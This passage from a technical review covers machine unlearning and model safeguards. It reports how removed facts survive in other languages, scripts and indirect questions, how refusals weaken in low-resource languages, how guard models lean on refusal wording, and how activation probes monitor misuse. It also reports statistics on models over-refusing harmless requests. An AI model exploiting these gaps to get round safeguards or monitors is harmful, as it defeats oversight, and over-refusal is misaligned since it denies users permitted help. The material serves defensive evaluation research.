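Each score averages three measures of answer quality. The score for the other invented authors nearly doubled but remained poor. The average probability of a correct answer about them rose only from 0.004 to 0.06, so even the improved method removed most of the model's confidence in facts it should have kept. Gradient ascent without a retain term is a harsh method, and the gain might be smaller with a gentler one. The recovery test also used only the original template. Fine-tuning on questions that use the new structures to ask about other people would show whether the removal had acted on the names or had only spread the suppression over more templates.

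In a larger benchmark, however, rewording a question rarely brought a removed fact back. Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct facts about recent events and removed some of them with six methods. They trained on one question per fact and held back three rewordings. After removal, scores on the rewordings differed from scores on the training questions by −3.7 to +1.6 points.

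This doesn't contradict the relearning result, because the models in that study had also stopped giving the names before anyone fine-tuned them again. The facts in the benchmark also covered many kinds of relation, so one template was less likely to dominate. Rewording mattered more for the facts the model should have kept, where scores fell by up to 20.7 points on the held-back questions. A developer who checks retained facts only in their training wording will underestimate the damage.

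### Translation as the largest rewording

A translation can change every word of a question and keep its meaning. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, tested knowledge removal across 174 combinations of language and script. They taught models from three families a set of facts, each model in one of 27 languages, then removed some of the facts in the same language. They used gradient difference, SimNPO (a simplified form of NPO), and RMU, which disrupts the model's internal representations of the text to be forgotten.

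To compare methods fairly, the researchers stopped each removal once it had closed about 95% of the gap in the training language. They measured that gap against a model that had never learned the facts:

access left = (probability after removal − probability if never learned) ÷ (probability before removal − probability if never learned)

If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.80 before removal and 0.31 afterwards, and a model that never learned the fact gives it 0.10, then the remaining access is (0.31 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10), or 30%.

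Each combination of question language and answer language is a separate way to retrieve a fact from a model. Skow and colleagues report that training a model to remove a fact in one combination removed it as fully in fewer than 20% of the others. The results vary widely by method.

| | SimNPO | Gradient difference | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed in the training language | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Removed when only the question changes language | 91% | 96% | 91% |
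| Removed when question and answer both change language | 82% | 111% | 64% |
| Other languages with at least 90% removed | 30% | 71% | 18% |
| Access left in the worst language | 49% | 26% | 75% |

In languages where gradient difference scores above 100%, correct answers became less likely than in a model that had never learned the facts, so some of its apparent lead is probably general damage to the model's output in those languages. Small changes can also produce large percentages in other languages, because learning the facts raised the probability of a correct answer by only 0.09 on average when both question and answer were in another language, compared with 0.82 in the training language.

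Most of the languages where removal transferred worst have little training data, but Russian and Chinese were also difficult. A removal can fail even when only the script changes. In one example, a fact was removed using Hindi questions written in the Latin alphabet. The probability of the correct answer fell from 0.54 to below 0.001 for that version of the question, but only from 0.98 to 0.96 for the same question in the usual Hindi script.

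Lizzo and Heck applied their own removal method to Llama 3 in English. The model then passed the TOFU test for forgetting in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi in Latin letters, but failed it in Hindi script. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), a later paper based on the same data, they argue that passing such a test in one form doesn't show that the information is inaccessible.

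### Choosing languages for the forget set

Skow and colleagues found that translating the forget set into every language and training on all of the translations did more damage to retained facts and to the model's writing in those languages. They therefore looked for a few languages in which removing the knowledge would also remove it in the others.

Their method, COVER, relies on a comparison much like the triplet test. Using harmless questions, it measures how much closer a question in one language is to its own translation than to the most similar other question in the target language:

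margin = similarity to the translation − highest similarity to any other question

A large average margin suggests that the model represents the two languages similarly, so removing knowledge in one is likely to remove it in the other. The simplest version of the method scores each language outside the forget set by its highest margin with any language in the set, then picks the set that gives the highest average score. A learned version adds other features and weights them using the results of past removals.

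With three languages out of six, COVER left 8% to 27% less access to the knowledge in the remaining languages than an average choice of three did. Picking the three languages that worked best individually was less effective, probably because they tended to cover the same other languages. On news articles with human translations, COVER's gains were only about 1% to 6%.

Choosing languages well doesn't solve the problem, however. When COVER's models wrote out answers in all six languages, they still revealed the full fact about 25% of the time and at least part of it about half the time.

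### Why studies disagree about transfer

Other studies disagree on how far removal in one language carries over to others. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues removed TOFU facts from Aya-Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, in one of ten languages at a time. They concluded that the effect stayed mostly within that language. After removal in English, for example, the model invented a prize for one author when asked in English but still correctly named the Prix Goncourt when asked in French.

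There were large exceptions. Removing knowledge in Russian cut the probability of the correct answers in English to 20% of its earlier value, and removing it in English cut the probability in Russian to 38% of its earlier value. Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar, but the correlation was only 0.35 to 0.40, so grammatical distance accounts for about 12% to 16% of the variation in transfer.

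In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) found much stronger transfer between some languages. They taught Qwen2.5-7B the TOFU facts in one language, removed some of them in another, and scored its answers from 0 to 100. The table shows the score in the language the model learned the facts in.

| Learned in | Before removal | Change after removal in the same language | Change after removal in English | Change after removal in Chinese |
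|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | – | −7 |
| German | 90 | −86 | −41 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −95 | −55 | −17 |
| Russian | 95 | −90 | −10 | −6 |
| Chinese | 82 | −77 | 0 | – |

Xiang and colleagues conclude that script and language family both affect how far removal in one language carries over to others. For removal in English, script seems to matter more, since the model lost more knowledge in Turkish, which uses the Latin alphabet but belongs to a different family, than in German or Russian.

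The Turkish result seems odd because, before removal, that model scored only 11 on the same questions in English, so there was little in English to remove. The researchers explain this by distinguishing the concepts that languages share from the output specific to each language. A model that had learned the facts in English scored 61 points higher on German questions when the prompt told it to answer in English. It could process the German question and retrieve the fact, but couldn't express it in German.

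Their measurements of representations fit this explanation. After removal, the early and middle layers still represented a question and its translation about as similarly as before, and most of the change was in the later layers. This is consistent with the semantic hub hypothesis, which says that languages share a representation space. Removal seems to leave the fact in that shared space and train the later layers not to produce it.

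If so, transfer should depend on how much of the output two languages share. An author's name has nearly the same spelling in English, German and Turkish, and so shares many tokens, but not in Russian or Chinese. Transfer should also depend on how the model learned the fact. Xiang and colleagues' models mostly had one strong way to express it, in the training language. Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues had taught their model every fact in all ten languages, so suppressing the output in one probably left nine other ways to express it. This explanation combines the two studies after the fact, and nobody has tested it directly by varying only the number of training languages.

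The strength of the removal matters too. Shao and colleagues also taught their model the facts in ten languages, yet removing them in one language eliminated most correct answers in the others. But the model lost more than half of its correct answers to neighbouring questions in those languages, so much of the apparent transfer was damage to neighbouring knowledge.

An attempt to reverse the removal also suggests that the facts survive. Xiang and colleagues changed the unlearned models' activations, using other authors' questions rather than the removed facts to work out the change. This restored about half of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. These are upper estimates, because they tuned the strength of the change on the facts they were trying to recover.

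Lizzo and Heck tried to remove the part shared across languages. Their method finds the directions in a model's weights that a set of facts depends on, then removes them. When they removed only the directions common to all the languages, the model passed the test for forgetting in every language. When they removed only the directions specific to one language, it passed in that language and kept the facts in the others. This is the most direct evidence for the division into shared and language-specific parts, but the researchers were testing their own method. The test also counts a removal as successful when it detects no difference from the reference model, which doesn't prove that no difference exists. The other methods had mostly failed this test even in English, so we can learn little about languages from their failures elsewhere.

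Removing a general tendency may transfer across languages more easily than removing facts. When Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues trained the same model in English to answer "Unknown" to questions that invited national stereotypes, stereotyped answers became much less common in all ten languages. Choosing "Unknown" requires no language-specific name or date, which would help the training carry over to other languages. The model may also have learned to choose "Unknown" for any multiple-choice question of that form. Testing it on questions in the same format that have a known answer would help rule this out.

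### When a removal should stay in one language

Removal shouldn't always transfer to other wordings and languages. A publisher might hold the rights to a French translation of a book whose English original is free to use. A model that must stop reproducing the French text should still be able to quote the English. The removal should target the French wording, and extending it to text with the same meaning in other languages would be spillover.

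Shao and colleagues tested both goals. In half of their benchmark, the model should lose a fact in all ten languages, and in the other half, only in the language used to remove it. They also paired each fact with a similar one that the model should keep, such as a detail about another hurricane from the same season. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers before and after SimNPO.

| | Goal: remove everywhere | Goal: remove in one language |
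|---|---|---|
| Target facts, language of removal | 70% → 3% | 79% → 5% |
| Target facts, other languages | 70% → 7% | 76% → 9% |
| Similar facts, language of removal | 70% → 73% | 79% → 78% |
| Similar facts, other languages | 70% → 32% | 75% → 26% |

For the second goal, the figure that fell to 9% should have stayed near 76%, and none of the six methods came close. But the researchers trained the models the same way for both goals, with forget and retain examples only in the language of removal. The training data therefore didn't specify what should happen in the other languages, and no single procedure could have met two opposite goals. Retain examples in those languages would specify this. They would be facts similar to the targets if the removal is meant to apply everywhere, and would include the target facts themselves if it is meant to stay in French.

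The last row matters for both goals because retain examples protected similar facts only in their own language. A general test can miss this damage. After gradient ascent in the one-language setting, the model had lost nearly all of the similar facts, but its accuracy on a multilingual reading test had fallen only from 81% to 79%.

### Indirect questions

A question can also avoid the forget set's wording by asking about something that depends on the fact. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote six kinds of indirect question and tested six removal methods on three models. They measured

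forget quality = 1 − (accuracy after removal ÷ accuracy before removal)

A fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% gives a forget quality of 75%. A negative value means the model became more accurate. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The questions illustrating each kind are invented.

| Kind of question | Example | Gradient ascent | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Who employs Mira Tolland?" | 72% | 72% | 22% |
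| Chain of facts | "In which country is Mira Tolland's employer based?" | 83% | 61% | 33% |
| Rule applied to a case | "Halden Optics gives its staff free eye tests. Does Mira Tolland get them?" | 77% | 63% | 7% |
| Other name for the subject | "Who employs this year's optics medallist?" | 69% | 60% | 82% |
| Shared property | "Which company employs both Mira Tolland and Pia Renn?" | 75% | 44% | 88% |
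| Elimination | "Mira Tolland has worked for Arden, Brill, Corvex and one other firm. Which?" | 33% | 31% | 81% |
| Reasoning back from a false consequence | "This woman has never worked in optics. Could she be Mira Tolland?" | 89% | 27% | 11% |

A developer who tested NPO only with direct questions would have greatly overestimated how much knowledge it removed. The indirect questions in earlier benchmarks were mostly chains of facts, which would have revealed only a small part of the problem. The hardest kind of question varied by method. Elimination questions were among the hardest for gradient ascent and NPO on all three models, but among the easiest for RMU on this model.

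Forget quality on indirect questions is hard to interpret, because a model can fail them by reasoning badly. One method, PALU, halved Llama's score on a general test of reasoning, which would lower its accuracy on indirect questions even if it still knew every fact. A model can also answer correctly without knowing the fact. One question in the benchmark asks on which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship, and a model that had forgotten he was French might guess Europe from his name. When the facts are invented, as in TOFU, researchers can measure how often a model that never learned them guesses correctly. Some methods gave negative forget quality, as low as −55%, so removal can change how a model handles a type of question in ways that have little to do with the fact.

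Qian and colleagues also tried to recover the removed facts without giving the models any new information. They often succeeded, and for five of the six methods the recovered share was usually higher for indirect questions than for direct ones. They suggest that removal mainly blocks the direct way to a fact and leaves its connections to other facts in place.

To remove a model's knowledge of Mira Tolland's employer, a developer could therefore start with a forget set that varies the grammar of the questions, covers a few well-chosen languages and scripts, and includes questions whose answers depend on the employer. The retain set should use the same structures and languages to ask about other people's employers. Without those examples, the easiest way to lower the loss may still be to make the model worse at a whole kind of question.

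## Building safeguards that respond to harm rather than to words

Removing knowledge from a model is meant to leave it unable to answer, whereas a safeguard leaves the knowledge in place and has to distinguish requests whose answers would do harm from those whose answers would not. The safeguard can be a filter on the text, the model's own trained refusals, or a classifier on the model's activations. The invented examples below concern a safeguard against helping burglars.

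| Where the safeguard acts | Miss | Spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A burglar's question contains none of the words on the filter's list | The filter blocks "How do I break into acting?" |
| Trained refusal | The model refuses a burglar's question in English but answers it in Hindi | The model won't help someone who is locked out of their own house |
| Internal representation | A burglar's question produces activations unlike those of the harmful training examples | A crime novelist's question scores as high as a burglar's |

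### Filters that read the text

A word list is a bag-of-words classifier with hand-chosen weights. It can do well on an ordinary test because word counts alone nearly separate toxic text from other text. But each word added to catch more harmful requests also blocks more harmless ones.

A developer can instead have a language model restate each request in plain English before filtering it. "How do I break into acting?" might become "How do I start a career as an actor?", which removes the alarming phrase "break into". Restating can also turn slang and other languages into wording the filter can handle. However, the filter then checks only the restatement, so it can miss a threat that the model has softened. Filtering both versions guards against this, but harmless requests can then be flagged for their original wording again.

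Guard models, which are language models trained to judge requests or replies, can also depend on particular phrases. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found that seven guard models relied partly on the wording of refusals when judging whether a reply was harmful. Their usual training data encourages this. Among replies that contain a refusal to a harmful request, one common training set has no harmful examples and another has 114 (0.58%). A guard model trained on such data can learn to treat an apology as a sign that a reply is safe, much as earlier classifiers learned to rely on word overlap.

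### Harmless requests that sound harmful

Alarming words can also trigger trained refusal on harmless prompts. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a model refused 59% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming but only 8% of plain ones. A probe for harm scored these harmless but alarming prompts at 0.23, compared with 0.98 for harmful prompts. The model also refused every harmful prompt that contained no alarming words, so its refusals of harmful prompts did not depend on such words in this test. The alarming and plain prompts came from different datasets, so other differences may explain part of the gap in refusal rates.

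Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace these refusals to the training examples. A typical loss for refusal training is

loss = α × loss on refusing harmful requests + (1 − α) × loss on answering harmless requests

One harmful request in the paper is for help with a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as real customers. Only the deception is harmful, but training also links the phrases "Can you help me" and "create a video" to refusal.

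To test this explanation, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request. A request about stealing documents from a locked filing cabinet became one about retrieving them "legally and securely". GPT-4o then rewrote these harmless requests to resemble the originals less and less. The table shows how often an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused them before and after refusal training.

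| Harmless request | Before training | After, α = 1 | After, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful part removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Light paraphrase | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Some details dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Only the general purpose kept | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

With α = 1, the model trained only on refusals, so it may have learned to refuse almost everything. In the last column, which is more informative, a light paraphrase hardly changed the refusal rate, so the model wasn't matching exact sentences. The rate fell clearly only when the rewrites dropped details such as the filing cabinet. Those rewrites changed both the content and the wording, so the experiment can't show which one the model was responding to.

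Xue and colleagues then used the harmless versions as training data. They compared 248 of these matched examples with about 22,000 ordinary harmless instructions.

| Llama 3 | Before training | Ordinary harmless data | Matched harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database questions refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Harmless requests refused, over-refusal benchmark | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
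| Harmful requests answered, SorryBench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched data greatly reduced spillover but led to a few more misses, and the model still refused most harmless requests in the benchmark designed to provoke over-refusal. No developer would release a model that refuses 96% of maths problems, so the gain over a well-tuned model is probably smaller. The researchers also identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so they counted refusals worded differently as answers.

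### Harm and refusal as separate signals

The low harm scores for alarming prompts suggest that a model can refuse a request without representing it as harmful. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found a direction that, when added to a model's activations, makes it refuse harmless instructions. Researchers often assumed that this direction also represented harm.

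Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested that assumption at two positions: the last token of the user's instruction, and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting markers a chat system adds. At each position, they computed one average activation for harmful requests the model refused and another for harmless requests it answered. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for requests the model handled wrongly.

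| Request | Closer average at the end of the instruction | Closer average at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Harmful and refused | Harmless and answered |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless and answered | Harmful and refused |

Activations at the end of the instruction grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, while those at the end of the prompt grouped by whether the model refused. The directions for harm and refusal were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2.

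Adding either direction can make a model refuse, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test in which the two would have different effects. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake and asked it to answer "Certainly" if this could cause harm and "No" otherwise. A vector that only encouraged refusal would leave the answer at "No". Adding the harm direction changed it to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally did not.

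Latent Guard uses this result to classify a request by the model's activation at the end of the instruction. It performed about as well as or better than Llama Guard 3 8B, a dedicated guard model. On harmful requests phrased persuasively, it was 75% accurate with Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard. It also did well on harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused.

The LessWrong forum post *harmfulness directions in olmo* warns that a harm direction, like other directions, can still respond to words rather than to harm. The post also found that different kinds of harm have related but distinct directions, so one average direction may miss some kinds.

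### What refusal responds to in different models

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asked how much of a model's moral knowledge affects its refusals. The main experiment used 42 pairs of similar requests, such as one to embezzle an employer's funds and one to manage them honestly. Reblitz-Richardson moved activations from one request to the other in OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, then restricted the transfer to a few directions associated with moral content to see how much of the full effect remained.

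| Moral directions transferred | Share of the effect on moral judgment | Share of the effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Transferring the harm direction alone gave a share of 0.33 for refusal. Adding more moral directions further increased the effect on judgment but not on refusal, which suggests that OLMo's refusals depend mainly on harm. The evidence isn't strong, because a confidence interval for the difference between judgment and refusal included zero. OLMo also refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in a separate test.

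Other models differed. In Llama-3.1-8B, moral directions accounted for 0.85 of the effect on refusal, and the harm direction alone for 0.59, so its refusals seem to depend on more moral content than harm alone. The result for Qwen2.5-7B was unclear. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the refusal direction resembled the harm direction, but Reblitz-Richardson didn't test this causally.

The study also tried to change models' judgments with the harm direction, as Zhao and colleagues had done. At first, this reversed 33% of replies from Qwen2.5-14B and 23% from Llama-3.1-8B. Reblitz-Richardson then repeated the Llama test with vectors of matched length and random directions as a control. This time the harm direction reversed none of the replies and pushed them toward "safe". The study's evidence that the harm direction causes these judgments therefore comes only from Qwen. A developer who steers with a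 harm direction should run the same control, because a large enough vector can change a model's answers whatever it represents.

### Even detection and uneven refusal across languages

Models often refuse a request in English but answer it in a language with less training data. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied why this happens in Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and major Indian languages. They translated matched harmful and harmless prompts into Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, then trained probes to identify the language at each layer.

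The language probe was 99.6% accurate at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18, the last layer. Random guessing would be 17% accurate, so layer 11 still contained some information about the language. At that layer, the average cosine similarity between harm directions was 0.95 for pairs of Indian languages and 0.90 for English paired with an Indian language.

The researchers also measured the difference in activations between requests that the model refused and requests that it answered. The length of this difference grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18, though part of the growth may reflect larger activations in later layers. The cosine similarity between this difference and the harm direction never exceeded 0.10, so the change that produces a refusal is nearly perpendicular to the one that registers harm. A model can therefore detect harm in every language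 and still refuse harmful requests more often in some languages than in others.

The two steps are still connected. Kompella and Mahajan took harmful requests in Indian languages that the model had answered, and added the harm direction at layer 10 for every generated token. The model then refused 65% of these requests, and only 4% of harmless ones. With a random direction of the same length, it refused about 13% of the harmful requests, so this result passed the kind of control that the Llama result failed.

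Detection was also somewhat weaker in the Indian languages than in English, which may explain some of the gap in refusal. The difference between harmful and harmless activations had a length of 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages, and harm probes were about 7 percentage points more accurate in English. In a partial check on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model answered 28% of harmful prompts in Indian languages and 7% in English, and a late layer again contributed most to refusal. That model doesn't reason before it answers, so the check couldn't test how refusal develops during reasoning.

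### How far one refusal direction reaches

A single refusal direction seems to work in many languages. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 languages and found roughly parallel refusal directions in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. When a direction from English, German or Thai was added, the models answered almost no harmful requests in most languages. In Yoruba, however, Gemma 2 9B still answered 28% of harmful requests after the English direction was added, down from 58%.

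*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) says Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language of the 14. Ivanova added Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia, and tested them on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. In the table, a higher separation score means that harmful and harmless prompts form more distinct groups.

| Language | Harmful requests answered | After adding the English direction | Separation score |
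|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.065 |

Ivanova built the English direction at layer 30. The Belarusian direction closely matched it at that layer, but the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to it, with a cosine similarity of about −0.01. The Bashkir direction matched English best at about layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at about layers 20 to 25. Directions built from Bashkir or Tajik didn't reliably control refusal in any of the languages, including their own.

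The two studies are compatible if the claim covers only languages in which the model already refuses fairly often. The method assumes that the model refuses the harmful prompts used to build the direction. If it answers nearly all of them in Bashkir, the direction contains little refusal. Poor machine translation could also obscure the difference between the two groups, and Ivanova checked the translations using knowledge of related languages rather than native fluency.

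These results don't show whether the model detects harm in Bashkir, because both studies measured activations after the end of the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations represent refusal rather than harm. Better separation between harmful and harmless requests at that position also doesn't always mean that the model refuses more harmful requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, Wang and colleagues found better separation in Yoruba (0.32) than in German (0.22), although the model answered 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

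### Activation classifiers in use

Several developers now monitor requests with classifiers that read the model's activations. These classifiers reuse what the model has already computed, so they need much less computation than having a second language model read everything. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system, which screens all traffic with a linear probe and sends suspicious exchanges to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate text classifier. In a trial, the system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous system. This rate measures how often the system would interrupt users, not how many harmful exchanges it misses.

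The probe averages its scores over a window of tokens because a high score on one alarming word could otherwise flag a whole exchange. But averaging over a long text can hide a short harmful passage. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found that probes trained on short texts generalised poorly to long ones. One of their solutions computes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest result, so that neither a single word nor the length of the text decides the outcome.

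They also trained the probes on "hard negatives", harmless requests that closely resemble attacks. This matters for cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers use much the same vocabulary. When a probe's score was neither clearly low nor clearly high, they passed the request to a language model, which happened for about 8% of requests. The combination had a lower error rate than either one alone, though the margins of error were wide. Their findings led to the use of probes in public versions of Gemini.

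In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) compared a probe on Reflection AI's Beam model with text monitors, including the general-purpose model Kimi K3. They labelled each request, action or explanation in a session separately, so the probe could learn that a harmless reply may follow a harmful request. The results below use thresholds chosen to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions.

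| Test | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages detected in agent sessions | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |
| Isolated harmful requests detected | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Isolated harmless requests flagged | 5.73% | 2.93% |

In one session, a user described destroying billing records as routine "sanitization". A probe that reads activations flagged the request and Kimi K3 did not, an example of detecting harm behind harmless words. But on isolated requests, text monitors did better when the developer could tolerate few false alarms. The probe had trained on over a million labelled passages from similar sessions, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy. Training a text classifier on the same labels would show how much of the probe's advantage comes from reading activations.

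People also deliberately look for requests that safeguards don't recognise, and none of these systems stops all of them.

### Choosing the signal, layer and languages

To judge whether a request is harmful, a developer should usually read the harm signal near the end of the user's instruction, then keep monitoring the reply. The refusal signal is better for predicting what the model is about to do. A useful test set for a harm probe includes harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. If the probe's output on these requests matches whether the model refuses, the probe is detecting refusal instead of harm.

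When the harm signal is reliable but the model still answers a harmful request, a separate classifier can block the reply. *HARC* (2026) instead proposes fine-tuning the model so that the harm and refusal directions work together. A low harm score could also overrule a refusal to reduce spillover, but this is riskier, because if the probe missed a harmful request, it would override the model's own refusal.

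The best layer is the one where the classifier detects harm most accurately in languages and phrasings left out of training. A language probe can help narrow the search, but neither it nor a token-identity probe should determine the choice. The Bashkir and Tajik results are a reason to test each language at several layers, or to give the classifier activations from more than one layer.

As with other probes, a threshold chosen in English may not work in another language. Suppose harmless requests score 0 on average, and harmful ones average 37 in English and 22 in Hindi, similar to the distances in Sarvam-30B. Assume also that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8, an invented figure.

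| Language and threshold | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| English, 18.5 | 1% | 1% |
| Hindi, 18.5 | 33% | 1% |
| Hindi, 11 | 8% | 8% |

The English threshold misses a third of harmful requests in Hindi, even though the direction is the same. A lower threshold catches most of these but flags eight times as many harmless requests, so calibration can't replace better detection. To set the threshold, the developer needs harmful and harmless examples in each language, checked by fluent speakers. Some of the harmless examples should share objects, actions and alarming words with the harmful ones.

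## Judging whether an intervention reached the meaning

Edits, removals, steering vectors, probes and safeguards can all miss reworded content or affect other content, so one test plan can cover all of them.

### A test plan for any intervention

The plan needs six kinds of prompt for each target. The examples below are for an edit that makes Halden Optics Mira Tolland's employer.

| Kind of prompt | Example | What a failure suggests |
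|---|---|---|
| Held-out paraphrase | "Whose payroll is Mira Tolland on?" | The edit depends on the wording used to build it |
| Translation | "Wer beschäftigt Mira Tolland?" | The edit depends on the language or script |
| Indirect question | "Who would pay for Mira Tolland's business trip?" | The model can state the fact but not use it |
| Lexical distractor | "Joren Tolland works for" | Spillover, from shared words or general damage |
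| Reworded distractor | "Whose payroll is Joren Tolland on?" | Spillover that doesn't need the phrase "works for" |
| Unrelated prompt | "At sea level, water boils at" | General damage |

The first three kinds measure misses and the last three measure spillover. The difference in spillover between the two kinds of distractor estimates how much of it is due to shared wording. For a safeguard, the first three kinds would be harmful requests and the last three harmless ones.

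*Cascade* (2026) provides a useful example of how to write the indirect questions. For each of 400 facts in TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, it uses the original question, one paraphrase and nine less direct prompts. Three of the nine ask about the person without requesting the fact, three give a partial clue, and three explicitly try to extract the fact.

Some interventions also need their own tests. For example, token injection tests a sparse autoencoder feature, belief-depth tests check an implanted fact, and fine-tuning on same-template questions tests a removal.

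The developer should run every prompt both before and after the intervention, because models are sensitive to wording even without it. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, each in its original wording and five paraphrases. Depending on the benchmark, the average model gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of the questions. Most models also scored lower on the paraphrases. GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases and nobody checked them by hand, so some of these differences may be due to paraphrases that changed a question's meaning.

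When an edit adds a new fact, the unedited model gives no useful baseline for that fact. The developer can instead test the model on similar facts it learned in training. If it correctly names a well-known person's employer in only 85% of wordings, an edit that works in 82% is about as good as one could expect.

### Checking that a paraphrase keeps the meaning

A language model can write the paraphrases if the instructions are strict. The instructions in *SAUL* (2026), a paper on unlearning, require each paraphrase to keep the same correct answer, change the sentence structure, and copy no more than three consecutive words. They also forbid replacing a concept with a related one, such as one profession with another.

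People should then check the paraphrases. Embedding similarity can remove some bad ones, but it can't replace this check, because distractors often scored higher than true paraphrases in the triplet test. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) used both steps. After a similarity filter, two native speakers per language judged whether each paraphrase kept the meaning and, separately, whether it read naturally. They accepted 96.0% of the English paraphrases without correction, but only 90.7% of the Russian and 70.7% of the Serbian. The corrections typically changed one to three words, but a single wrong word can turn a paraphrase into a distractor. Without this check, a developer might blame the intervention for failures caused by bad translations.

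Translation can be more reliable than this. When native speakers checked 100 machine translations per language for Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, they suggested only changes of style. Most of the sentences were very short, which probably helped. Finding no errors in a sample of 100 is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3%.

The people who check paraphrases shouldn't see the model's answers, because the answers could influence their judgment. In *Hallucination-R1* (2026), at least three people judged each of 500 pairs, seeing only the original question and its paraphrase. They decided whether the two had the same intent and referred to the same things.

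Distractors need the opposite check, since changing a word doesn't always change the meaning. *ALEE* (2026) filters its distractors with a natural language inference model. It rejects a distractor if the model judges that each sentence follows from the other, or if the model assigns a probability above 80% to either direction. Inference models can themselves rely on shared words, so people should check a sample of the distractors as well.

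### Holding out whole families of phrasing

As with probes, the developer should hold out whole families of phrasing for the test. A random split could put "Who employs Mira Tolland?" in the data used to build the intervention and "Who is Mira Tolland's employer?" in the test, so a high score might show only that the intervention handles near-copies.

Skow and colleagues provide a useful list of types of rewording, drawn from a linguistic classification of paraphrases. The types include changes of vocabulary, voice, word order and sentence type. They reworded questions in up to 24 ways and kept the original wording as a control. After removal, rewordings that changed a modal verb such as "can" or "might" left the correct answer most accessible in all three model families they tested. Changes of sentence type and clause structure also ranked high. In one case, the correct name had a probability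 of 0.83 after a prompt that began "Tell me the full name", but 0.62 after one that began "What is the full name".

That difference shows a gap in the *SAUL* instructions, which require a paraphrase to remain the same type of question. They work well for writing one family, but a developer who used them for the whole test would leave out requests and unfinished statements.

Languages and scripts are families too. Karne tested whether SAE features detect the content that their automatically written labels describe. The features missed that content up to four times as often in Serbian as in an English rewording. They missed it up to 1.35 times as often in Serbian Cyrillic as in Serbian Latin script, even though software can convert between the two without loss. A test in one script therefore can't replace a test in the other.

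A developer who repeatedly adjusts an intervention to improve its score on the held-out families gradually fits it to them. It is safer to build the intervention on some families, choose its settings on others, and use a third group only once, for the final test.

### How many facts and how many phrasings

Suppose a developer edits 200 facts and tests each with five held-out paraphrases. The model gives the new answer to 780 of the 1,000 prompts, or 78%. If the results were independent, the 95% interval would extend on either side by

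1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22 ÷ 1,000) = 2.6 percentage points

But an edit that fails on one paraphrase of a fact is more likely to fail on the others. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies a standard correction from survey statistics, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample size = number of prompts ÷ design effect

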